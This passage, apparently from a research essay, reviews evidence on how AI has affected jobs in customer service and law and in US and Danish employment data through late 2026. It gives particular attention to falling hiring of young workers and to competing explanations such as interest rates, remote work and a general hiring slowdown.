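|---|---|---|
| Klarna said that AI was doing the work of 700 staff | February 2024 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba extended its autonomous system to all support workers | September 2024 | 1.8 |
| Salesforce said that it had cut 4,000 support jobs | September 2025 | 2.8 |
| Philippine contact centers were still adding jobs | December 2025 | 3.1 |

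The fastest companies made large cuts about one to three years after a usable tool appeared. For the occupation as a whole, nobody has yet measured a large loss of jobs that is clearly due to AI, more than three years after ChatGPT's release and more than five years after the GPT-3 assistant of 2020. ChatGPT's release is probably the fairer starting point, because the earlier tool could only advise people.

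The mix of questions probably slowed displacement the most. AI started with the short, simple ones, which make up a larger share of chats than of working hours. Suppose AI takes over two thirds of a company's chats, which took staff 4 minutes each, and the rest take 20 minutes each. This saves only 29 percent of staff time. If the number of chats grew by 7 percent a year, the company would need as many staff as before within about five years.

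Preparation also took time, as Nubank's ten versions show. Mistakes took time too, since a customer frustrated by the AI can need more of an employee's time than one who never used it. Better models should reduce the time lost to mistakes faster than the time spent on preparation, because a company still has to decide which payments or refunds an AI may approve.

Cheap labor also gave companies less reason to replace people. According to Rogelberg, contact center workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, compared with about $2,866 in the United States. An AI system that costs $1,500 a month for each worker it replaces would save money in the United States but not in many Philippine offices. The US Congress is considering a bill to discourage companies from sending contact center work abroad. If the bill made offshore staff more expensive, companies would have more reason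 to automate, unless it also guaranteed customers the right to speak to a person.

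## What happened when AI entered legal work

Lawyers spend much of their time reading and writing, which language models do well, but a mistake can lead a client to lose the case and a lawyer to lose their license. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where errors do serious harm. If they are right, law should change more slowly than customer service, where a wrong answer usually does little harm and workers don't need a license.

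### Experiments with law students

In *Lawyering in the Age of AI* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 59 students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School test GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. After about two hours of training, each did four tasks of the kind that firms give new lawyers, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the work without knowing which tasks had been done with GPT-4. They paid everyone a flat fee, so nobody gained by working slowly.

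| Task | Time without GPT-4 | Time with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade, on a four-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint that starts a lawsuit | 161 minutes | 122 minutes | 24% | +0.17 |
| Simple contract | 70 minutes | 48 minutes | 32% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 37 minutes | 29 minutes | 21% | +0.07 |
| Memo of advice to a client | 244 minutes | 216 minutes | 12% | −0.07 |

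Only the contract grades improved by a statistically significant amount. Students saved 19 percent of their time across all four tasks. The memo lowered the overall saving because it took longest and GPT-4 helped least with it. On the complaint and the contract, weaker students' grades improved most, much as beginners gained most from the customer service assistant. Strong and weak students saved similar amounts of time.

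*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools in late 2024. Each of 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and two with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them.

LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which describes the first version of the paper, reports that the quality of students' work improved in four of the six tasks, by 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI. Students also finished five of the six tasks faster, by 12 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 14 to 37 percent with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the one contract they drafted. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or citations, while work done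 with Vincent AI contained 3, about as many as work done without AI.

The published version reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. Time savings alone can't explain the top of that range, since finishing a task in 37 percent less time raises output per hour by only 59 percent. The measure apparently also includes improvements in quality. An employer who wants the same work from fewer people can rely only on the time savings.

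Both were laboratory studies of students. No real client or judge depended on the results, and no supervising lawyer had to spend time correcting them. The tools they tested are now more than two years old, so current ones probably save more time. The time saved also depends on the kind of help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment with 206 law students in which AI that highlighted the key passages of a complaint cut working time by 30 percent, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

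### Studies of working lawyers

For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave up to two months' access to paid AI tools to 91 people working in legal aid, which is free help for people who can't afford a lawyer. Afterwards, 90 percent reported being more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium or high increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. Participants mostly used the tools for low-risk tasks such as summaries and first drafts.

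Everyone in the pilot got the tools, so it can't show how much AI itself helped. But Chien and Kim randomly chose some participants to receive examples, office hours and other support, and this group did significantly better on a range of measures. Offices that hand out accounts without this support may adopt AI more slowly. The time saved is unlikely to eliminate jobs in legal aid, because about 90 percent of low-income Americans lack adequate legal help.

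*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the best evidence on practicing lawyers, an experiment by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. They followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had used AI scored the drafts. AI raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 65th percentile. Only 91 lawyers completed the experiment.

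At the end of the experiment, all the lawyers reviewed a patent draft without AI. Experienced lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that lawyers with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain, although they had gained more than their seniors while using the tool. The comparison among junior lawyers is weak because only 24 took the final test, 7 of them without earlier access to AI. Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

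In a newer trial, by contrast, law students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even without it, Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Whether AI teaches lawyers skills or only helps them with the task at hand matters for hiring, because firms recruit graduates partly to train them into the experienced lawyers they will need later.

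### Checking the work and answering for it

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Specialist tools reduced the problem, but *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that research tools from the main legal publishers still gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those versions are now old, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, according to LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

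The risk of sanctions hasn't stopped lawyers from using AI. An analysis from Stanford CIS, an internet law center, covers 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which a filing probably contained errors introduced by AI. Solo practices and small firms made up 90 percent of the firms involved, and they may have nobody else to check a draft.

Checking AI output reduces displacement more than it delays use, because it uses up part of the time saved. The students who drafted a complaint with GPT-4 saved 39 minutes. If each extra citation check takes five minutes, eight checks would cancel that saving.

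This obstacle to displacement is getting smaller. Harvey, a legal AI company, runs a benchmark of complex legal tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best model met every requirement on about 7 percent of the tasks in May 2026 and 25 percent in October. Models do much better on individual requirements, and one model tested on the benchmark in June met 83 percent of them. But if a task had ten independent requirements, a model with an 83 percent chance of meeting each one would meet all ten only about 16 percent of the time.

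Responsibility has to rest with a licensed person however good the models become. Filevine's *The Law of the Hallucination* explains that lawyers who sign a filing have the same duties even if someone or something else wrote the text. This protects the work of the partner who signs but not of the juniors who draft. Suppose a case needs 40 hours of drafting by juniors and 10 hours of review by a partner. If AI does the drafting and review rises to 15 hours, total hours fall by 70 percent even though the partner works more.

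### Confidentiality, billing and the right to practice

Some clients forbid their law firms to use AI, and some firms ask for consent before giving it confidential documents. Zhang and colleagues model the client's decision with a simple rule. If AI brings a benefit b, and the expected loss from errors and leaks is a share ρ of the value at stake, v, the client allows AI when

v ≤ b/ρ

If using AI brings a client a benefit of $5,000 and an expected loss of 0.1 percent of the matter's value, the client allows it on matters worth up to $5 million. If safer tools halve the expected loss, the limit rises to $10 million. Confidentiality therefore mainly delays the use of AI, and the delay is longest for the most valuable work. The economists have no data on whether the clients with the most at stake are the ones who forbid AI.

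Hourly billing gives firms a reason not to save time. If a firm charges $600 an hour and AI cuts a ten-hour job to seven hours, the bill falls from $6,000 to $4,200. To keep its revenue, the firm has to raise its rate to $857 an hour, find more work, or charge a fixed fee of $6,000.

LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that 74 percent of legal aid organizations used AI in 2025, twice the share reported for the profession as a whole. This may be because they don't depend on billing clients by the hour, but their long queues of clients may explain the difference just as well. Since then, use has spread to firms that bill by the hour. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83 percent of more than 700 lawyers surveyed in June 2026 used AI, though gains in efficiency lagged. Hourly billing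 now seems to affect mainly who benefits from the saved time, and it delays job cuts where clients don't press for lower bills.

Restrictions on who may practice law probably delay displacement the most. Choi and colleagues note that lawyers have used rules against unauthorized practice to limit technologies that threatened demand for their services. Most American states also bar people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms, so an AI company generally can't open a firm and undercut existing ones. It has to sell its software to lawyers, who decide whether to replace their own staff.

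These rules don't stop people from representing themselves. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of civil cases in American federal courts with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in the year to September 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions from prisoners, most of whom had always represented themselves, in the same 89 districts. They estimate that the share has risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions since 2022, mostly in the last year and mostly in cases that require a lot of drafting. AI is a likely cause, but other gradual changes could also fit the timing.

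Between 2022 and 2025, the number of self-represented cases rose from about 22,000 to 41,000, while cases in which every party had a lawyer rose from about 169,000 to 205,000. Households also spent more on legal services than the pre-pandemic trend implied. So far, AI seems to have helped people bring cases they might otherwise have dropped, and there is little sign that it has taken paying clients from lawyers. There is also evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, which suggests that an AI draft is a poor substitute for a lawyer.

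### What large firms and their clients have changed

The 100 highest-earning American law firms increased revenue by 13 percent in 2025. At the 50 of them that Thomson Reuters tracks, billable hours rose by only 0.1 percent and hourly rates by about 9 percent. The revenue and hours figures come from different samples, so they don't match exactly, but there is no sign in them that AI is making the most expensive lawyers cheaper.

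Part of the rise in rates may come from a change in the mix of work. Suppose a firm bills 50 hours at $1,200 and 50 at $800, an average of $1,000. If clients take half of the $800 work elsewhere, the average rises to $1,067 although no price has changed. Thomson Reuters describes companies moving routine matters to cheaper firms, and midsize firms' hours grew by about 5 percent in the second half of 2025. But clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms before generative AI.

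Companies could also do more legal work themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company brings a type of work in-house when it needs at least

q* = F/(p − c)

hours of it a year. Here F is the yearly cost of keeping the expertise, p is the outside price per hour and c is the company's own cost per hour. With F at $300,000, p at $600 and c at $200, the threshold is 750 hours. If AI lowers F to $250,000 and c to $150, the threshold falls to 556. If outside firms use AI too and cut their price to $500, it goes back up to 714. This may be why the share of privately employed lawyers who work outside law firms was 29.0 percent in 2024, almost the same as the 28.7 percent in 2019.

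*New Research* (Pasternak, 2026), a survey of 300 in-house legal staff, finds that law firms are passing on some savings from AI to clients and that companies are preparing for a new approach to billing. Everlaw, which published the survey, sells AI tools to legal departments.

Some firms are also spending on technology staff. Cooley, a large American firm, was recruiting for 14 technology positions at its new AI subsidiary in September 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026). Fourteen jobs are too few to show that engineers are replacing junior lawyers. Legora, a legal AI company, reported annual recurring revenue above $200 million in October 2026, according to Neely's *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes* (2026). Even if all of that came from American lawyers, it would average only about $230 per lawyer.

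### Jobs for lawyers, paralegals and graduates

The United States had about 864,800 jobs for lawyers in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to grow 4 percent by 2034, according to Brewminate. Zhang and colleagues find that law firms employed 4.1 percent more lawyers in 2024 than their 2010 to 2019 trend predicted. Other companies employed 13.6 percent fewer than their own trend predicted, but most of that shortfall had appeared by 2022. Companies' employment of lawyers and of paralegals, who prepare documents and research under a lawyer's supervision, was unrelated to how much AI their industries used. These figures stop in 2024, before the best current tools existed.

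The job market for junior legal staff looks weaker. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60 percent since 2023, while the number of solicitors, as lawyers in Britain are usually called, has continued to grow. AI may not be the cause, since vacancies can also fall when the economy is weak or fewer people quit. Still, the pattern is consistent with the rule on responsibility, which protects qualified lawyers but not their assistants.

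The Australian firm MinterEllison is cutting its graduate intake, partly because of AI. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) calls it the first major Australian firm to admit this. Firms have a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so national counts of graduate hiring would be much better evidence than one firm's explanation.

### Comparison with automated document review

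Lawyers have seen software take over junior work before. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and firms used to pay lawyers to read every document to find them. With predictive coding, a lawyer marks a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the sample to sort the rest. In March 2011 the New York Times ran the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software." Tests found that the software was significantly more precise than manual review.

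Yet the number of lawyers kept growing. By Zhang and colleagues' trend estimates, employment of lawyers rose 1.6 percent a year at law firms and 5.5 percent a year at other companies from 2010 to 2019, which adds up to about a quarter more lawyers. But the economy was recovering from a recession, and the total could hide losses among the temporary lawyers who did much of the reviewing. In 2024, thirteen years after the headline, Choi and colleagues still described predictive coding as becoming more prominent and thought it displaced lawyers' work only to a certain degree.

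Generative AI has spread among lawyers much faster than predictive coding did. Most lawyers in the Bloomberg Law survey were using it within four years of ChatGPT's release. Predictive coding took over one task, so firms could move junior lawyers to research and drafting. Generative AI can do much of that work too, which leaves graduates fewer tasks to move to. The growth in lawyers' jobs after 2011 is therefore a better guide to the prospects of experienced lawyers than to those of graduates.

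## What employment data show by late 2026

Customer service and law together account for just over 2 percent of American jobs. National records, which cover every occupation, show no large loss of jobs to AI up to late 2026. But since 2022, fewer young people have been getting jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists agree on this decline but not on how much of it AI caused.

### Total employment

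American employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, and the unemployment rate was 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Job growth that slow would normally worry economists, but unemployment has barely changed because employers are also laying off few people.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan research center, has looked for effects of AI on employment in national data several times. Its first analysis measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found no discernible disruption, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* describes a later analysis in which the mix was still not changing fast enough to suggest a massive shift. The lab's update of October 14, 2026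 again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The mix of occupations is a good measure of large shifts between kinds of work, but it can't show who holds the jobs. If accounting firms stopped hiring graduates and kept more of their experienced staff, the share of accountants would not change.

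The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job advertisements, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, give a less reassuring estimate. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and the two groups calculate that it would have 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. They attribute the 1.5 million gap to people employers never hired (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

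The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the other 800,000 missing jobs depend on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had been expected to grow a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, the gap would shrink by about 600,000. The two groups also say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. April 2023 was close to the top of that boom, so some of the lost jobs might have disappeared even without AI.

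### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million workers in total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

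Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson, who has publicized job losses among young workers, therefore sees no economy-wide displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The often-quoted 19 percent gap comes from comparing these two results (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The 16 percent figure from an earlier version of the study, often reported in the news, is not comparable because it came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting each firm as a whole.

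Workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups did well over the same period. Their employment grew by about 10 percent.

Although the loss is large for the people it affects, it is small for the economy. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-percentage-point gap in growth therefore amounts to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs at these firms.

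Differences in hiring explain the employment gap. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, but hiring rates, which had been similar, diverged. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate occupations in which customers mostly hand tasks to the AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing over tasks lost about 10 percentage points more of their young workers. For workers over 40 that relationship was close to zero, while the occupations in which people worked alongside Claude gained staff over 40. This is probably the best evidence that AI contributes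 to the gap, because a general slump in office hiring should not depend on how people use a chatbot.

Government records show a similar pattern. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI*, cite a Census Bureau paper in which Tucker found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4 percent in detailed groups of industries and states. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on total unemployment to be slight.

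### Why national surveys show a smaller gap

ADP's customers are larger than the average American employer, and a larger share are manufacturers and a smaller share are shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against 2022 to 2024 data from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table compares employment growth among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

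| Sector | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The survey's overall gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the survey and ADP's data agree closely about offices in finance, information and professional services, where generative AI spread early. Nearly all the disagreement comes from schools, hospitals and government. Part of the disagreement is an artifact of a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, made to count more immigrants. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points, which is still about a third of ADP's.

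A more serious possibility is that young people are finding the same kinds of work at employers outside the sample. ADP's panel includes only firms that existed throughout the period, and Americans have been founding businesses at an unusually high rate. If new firms hired many of these young people, the 19 percent figure would overstate the national loss. The results look similar when the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, but few of ADP's customers are very small firms.

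### Graduates of 2026

Studies of new graduates seem to contradict each other, though two from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, compares college majors by their exposure to AI. Among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Smith (2026) of the Dallas Fed likewise concludes, in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, that employers want fewer people for work that AI can do more efficiently.

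Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no statistically significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with the four previous summers. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They compared summers because unemployment in this group is always highest in June, July and August, by nearly two percentage points. The result was the same whether they looked at graduates alone or compared them with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

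Many graduates without work don't count as unemployed because they haven't looked for a job in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in the rate in 2026.

Their result is good evidence against predictions of a sudden crisis for the class of 2026, such as the warning by Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, that graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because if AI had already reduced hiring by 2024 or 2025, 2026 would look normal compared with those summers.

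The two results can also both be right because they measure different things. An accounting graduate who takes a restaurant job earns less but still counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not change. Dial telephones similarly pushed some young women into restaurant work. The affected group may also be too small to notice in a figure for all graduates. If a fifth of graduates have highly exposed majors and 5 percent of that fifth lose the chance of a job, only one graduate in a hundred is affected. A change of that size is very hard to detect in the Current Population Survey, which has a much smaller sample than ADP's records.

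### Longer searches for work

The unemployment rate depends on how often people lose jobs and on how quickly they find new ones. If a share s of workers becomes unemployed each month and a share f of the unemployed finds work, the rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month (s) and 25 percent of unemployed people find one (f), unemployment is 3.8 percent and the average search lasts four months. If f falls to 20 percent, unemployment rises to 4.8 percent and the average search lasts five months, even though the rate of job loss hasn't changed.

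*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026, Cleveland Fed) finds that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs faster than before.

Other economists don't find that exposed workers have done worse. SIEPR found that unemployment had risen slightly less among the most exposed fifth of workers than among the least exposed fifth, and the Yale researchers found no increase in how long people from exposed occupations stayed unemployed. Neither finding is firm, because SIEPR and the Yale researchers rank occupations differently, and the differences in unemployment are so small that a different ranking can reverse the result.

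The Richmond Fed found that between November 2022 and September 2025, the chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for people strongly attached to work and by only 2 points for those who move in and out of the labor force, a bigger difference than in any previous recession. The fall was largest for strongly attached workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. But that group is small, and *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the total decline since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed occupations. AI's direct effect on exposed occupations can therefore explain at most about half of the decline, and probably less, because whatever made searches longer for everyone else affected exposed workers too.

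The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the national long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. But people who have been out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic, and college graduates, once rare among them, are becoming more common.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies were also starting to correct for overhiring during the pandemic, and many had moved to remote work. Each of these changes could have reduced office hiring. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that were similar in one of these respects but differed in their exposure to AI. The table shows how much employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed from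 November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison holds constant | Relative change in employment | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | ±10 |
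| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies and banks. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which advertisements for exposed jobs began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Its economists think rising rates fit that timing better than AI does. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in the census records to monetary policy.

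Interest rates have become a weaker explanation for the employment gap between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI. Rates stopped rising and later fell, while the gap kept growing.

Relative to the occupations least exposed to AI, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and returned to that level by November 2022. A simple correction of pandemic over-hiring would have ended there, but employment fell about 17 points further. The gap also remains without technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious. Excluding them also tests whether the gap came from a 2022 change in American tax law that made software development more expensive.

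Economists disagree about whether remote work, rather than AI, explains weak junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. New recruits may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less worth hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to ADP's payroll records, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used other data, from online professional profiles and job advertisements. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of higher unemployment among 2026 graduates in occupations that allow remote work, so remote work is still a serious alternative to AI as an explanation.

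Controlling for education changes the estimate most, halving the gap and leaving a margin of error that includes zero. Students who spent part of their education in closed schools may have graduated with weaker skills, which would reduce employers' demand for graduates even without AI. But AI does best at the book knowledge that colleges teach, so holding education constant may also remove part of AI's effect. If so, the AI effect lies between 9 and 18 points. This range assumes that interest rates, remote work and other causes contribute nothing, which favors the AI explanation.

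The gap also appears in occupations where less than 30 percent of workers have college degrees, so weaker graduates can't explain it there. In these occupations, the least exposed jobs grew and the most exposed shrank, and the difference extended to workers as old as 30.

### A general hiring slowdown could look like AI

The simplest rival explanation, a slowdown in hiring, may also be the strongest. American employers cut their hiring rate by about a fifth between 2022 and 2025, and such a slowdown hurts newcomers more than people who already have jobs. Even without AI, it can also affect exposed occupations more, because those jobs more often require a degree, so people start them later.

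Suppose everyone enters exposed jobs at 22 and less exposed jobs at 18, nobody changes occupation, and all employers hire a fifth fewer newcomers for three and a half years. In exposed jobs, seven eighths of workers aged 22 to 25 started during the slowdown, so employment in this age group falls by 17.5 percent. In less exposed jobs, workers of the same age all started before the slowdown, so their number does not fall. The resulting gap is almost as large as the one in ADP's records.

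The example is exaggerated, because young people change jobs often and many enter less exposed work after 22. If it explained the gap, the gap should vanish in occupations that people enter at the same age, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. In the most exposed occupations, firms have cut hiring of young people so much that the age group has shrunk.

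Meng and Chen note similar relative declines among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when there was no generative AI. The United States has had no recession since 2022, which makes the current decline harder to explain as part of the business cycle. But the earlier declines show that these occupations were already risky places to start a career in a weak market.

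After these tests, AI remains a likely cause of part of the employment gap among young workers, but the tests don't settle how large that part is. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive and warn that estimates allowing for changes at each firm have become more sensitive to technical choices.

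### How large a loss the null results could miss

A study may find no effect because there was none or because the data were too noisy to show it. Meng and Chen asked how many jobs AI could have displaced without the losses showing up in the main American studies. In their benchmark, employers turn every hour AI saves into job cuts.

Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI. If h is the share of an occupation's working time that involves AI, the model says that employment changes by

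ln(employment after / employment before) = −q × h

where q is 0.36 if employers convert all the saved time into job cuts and 0 if they convert none. Meng and Chen repeated the Yale comparison of more and less exposed occupations with Current Population Survey data. The upper end of the resulting range for q was 0.39. The data are therefore consistent with no job loss at all and also with full conversion.

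| Share of working time with AI | Loss if employers convert all saved time | Largest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (national average, mid-2026) | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 10.2% | 11.0% |

Of 159 million payroll jobs, 2.4 percent is about 3.9 million. The Yale researchers could in principle have found "no discernible disruption" even if that many jobs were missing. The same approach gave an upper limit of 0.45 for another well-known null result.

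However, employment losses several times as large as the time saved would have shown up in the data. If Meng and Chen's assumptions hold, these studies rule out a loss of a tenth of all jobs. The size of the loss that could go undetected is limited by how little time people have spent using AI so far, and that limit will rise as use grows.

Meng and Chen's calculation is sensitive to its assumption that time spent with AI is proportional to an occupation's exposure. If AI hours rose just over 10 percent more steeply with exposure than the calculation assumes, the data would exclude full conversion in the Yale comparison. Meng and Chen also acknowledge making several choices after seeing the results. Their central point still holds, because a null result that only just fails to exclude the largest plausible effect provides little evidence about a moderate one.

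Meng and Chen also examined a larger government survey of employers, covering 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. With that survey, the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before they could rule out full conversion. If the error came only from sample size, that would take four to eight times as much data.

Null results about unemployment have the same weakness. Anthropic's economists found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers. When Meng and Chen repeated the comparison, they estimated that unemployment had risen by 0.21 percentage points more in exposed occupations, but the range ran from a relative fall of 0.15 points to a relative rise of 0.58. Their study could not have distinguished a half-point rise from zero, though such a rise would matter a great deal to the people affected.

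### Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard have better data than anyone in the United States because they can link what Danish workers say about chatbots to official records of their jobs and pay. Their earlier work found no effect on earnings or hours. Their 2026 results show a decline in employment among young workers, but according to Meng and Chen it is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. Assuming that only young workers lost jobs, Meng and Chen estimate the loss at roughly a third of the working time that AI saved.

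If AI were behind the Danish decline, losses should be larger where employers encourage its use. They aren't, which counts against AI as the main cause and is more direct evidence than any comparison of American occupations. AI could still have contributed, because an employer may stop recruiting when it expects AI to do the work later, before it encourages anyone to use a chatbot, and workers may use chatbots heavily without encouragement.

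The American evidence suggests the opposite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude, and found that the decline among young workers in the most exposed occupations was sharpest, at about 19 percent, in the states that use it most. But heavy Claude users are more likely to live in places with many technology firms, which have had other reasons to stop hiring. Comparing workplaces within a small country is less open to that objection than comparing California with Mississippi.

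### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements are the evidence most people hear about, but they are among the least reliable. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI. The company said it was reducing bureaucracy, but Fortune describes how the cuts became part of the debate about AI. Critics call it "AI washing" when companies attribute cuts to AI that they would have made anyway.

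Executives have reason to blame layoffs on AI even when it isn't the cause, because investors may reward a company that says AI has made it more efficient and punish one that says sales are weak. Companies that sell AI have a further reason, since the layoffs also advertise their product. Other executives have reason to keep quiet about AI because it can anger their staff and customers. Company statements can therefore overstate or understate how many layoffs AI causes, and nobody knows which error is larger.

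The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls AI a convenient scapegoat for job cuts. Fairlie and Wu quote him as saying that until December 2025 it "was not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in denying that their products destroy jobs. His claim is also too strong, since AI was already answering most of Klarna's customer service chats in 2024. But by his own account, AI is a more plausible cause of cuts made in 2026 than of those made in 2025.

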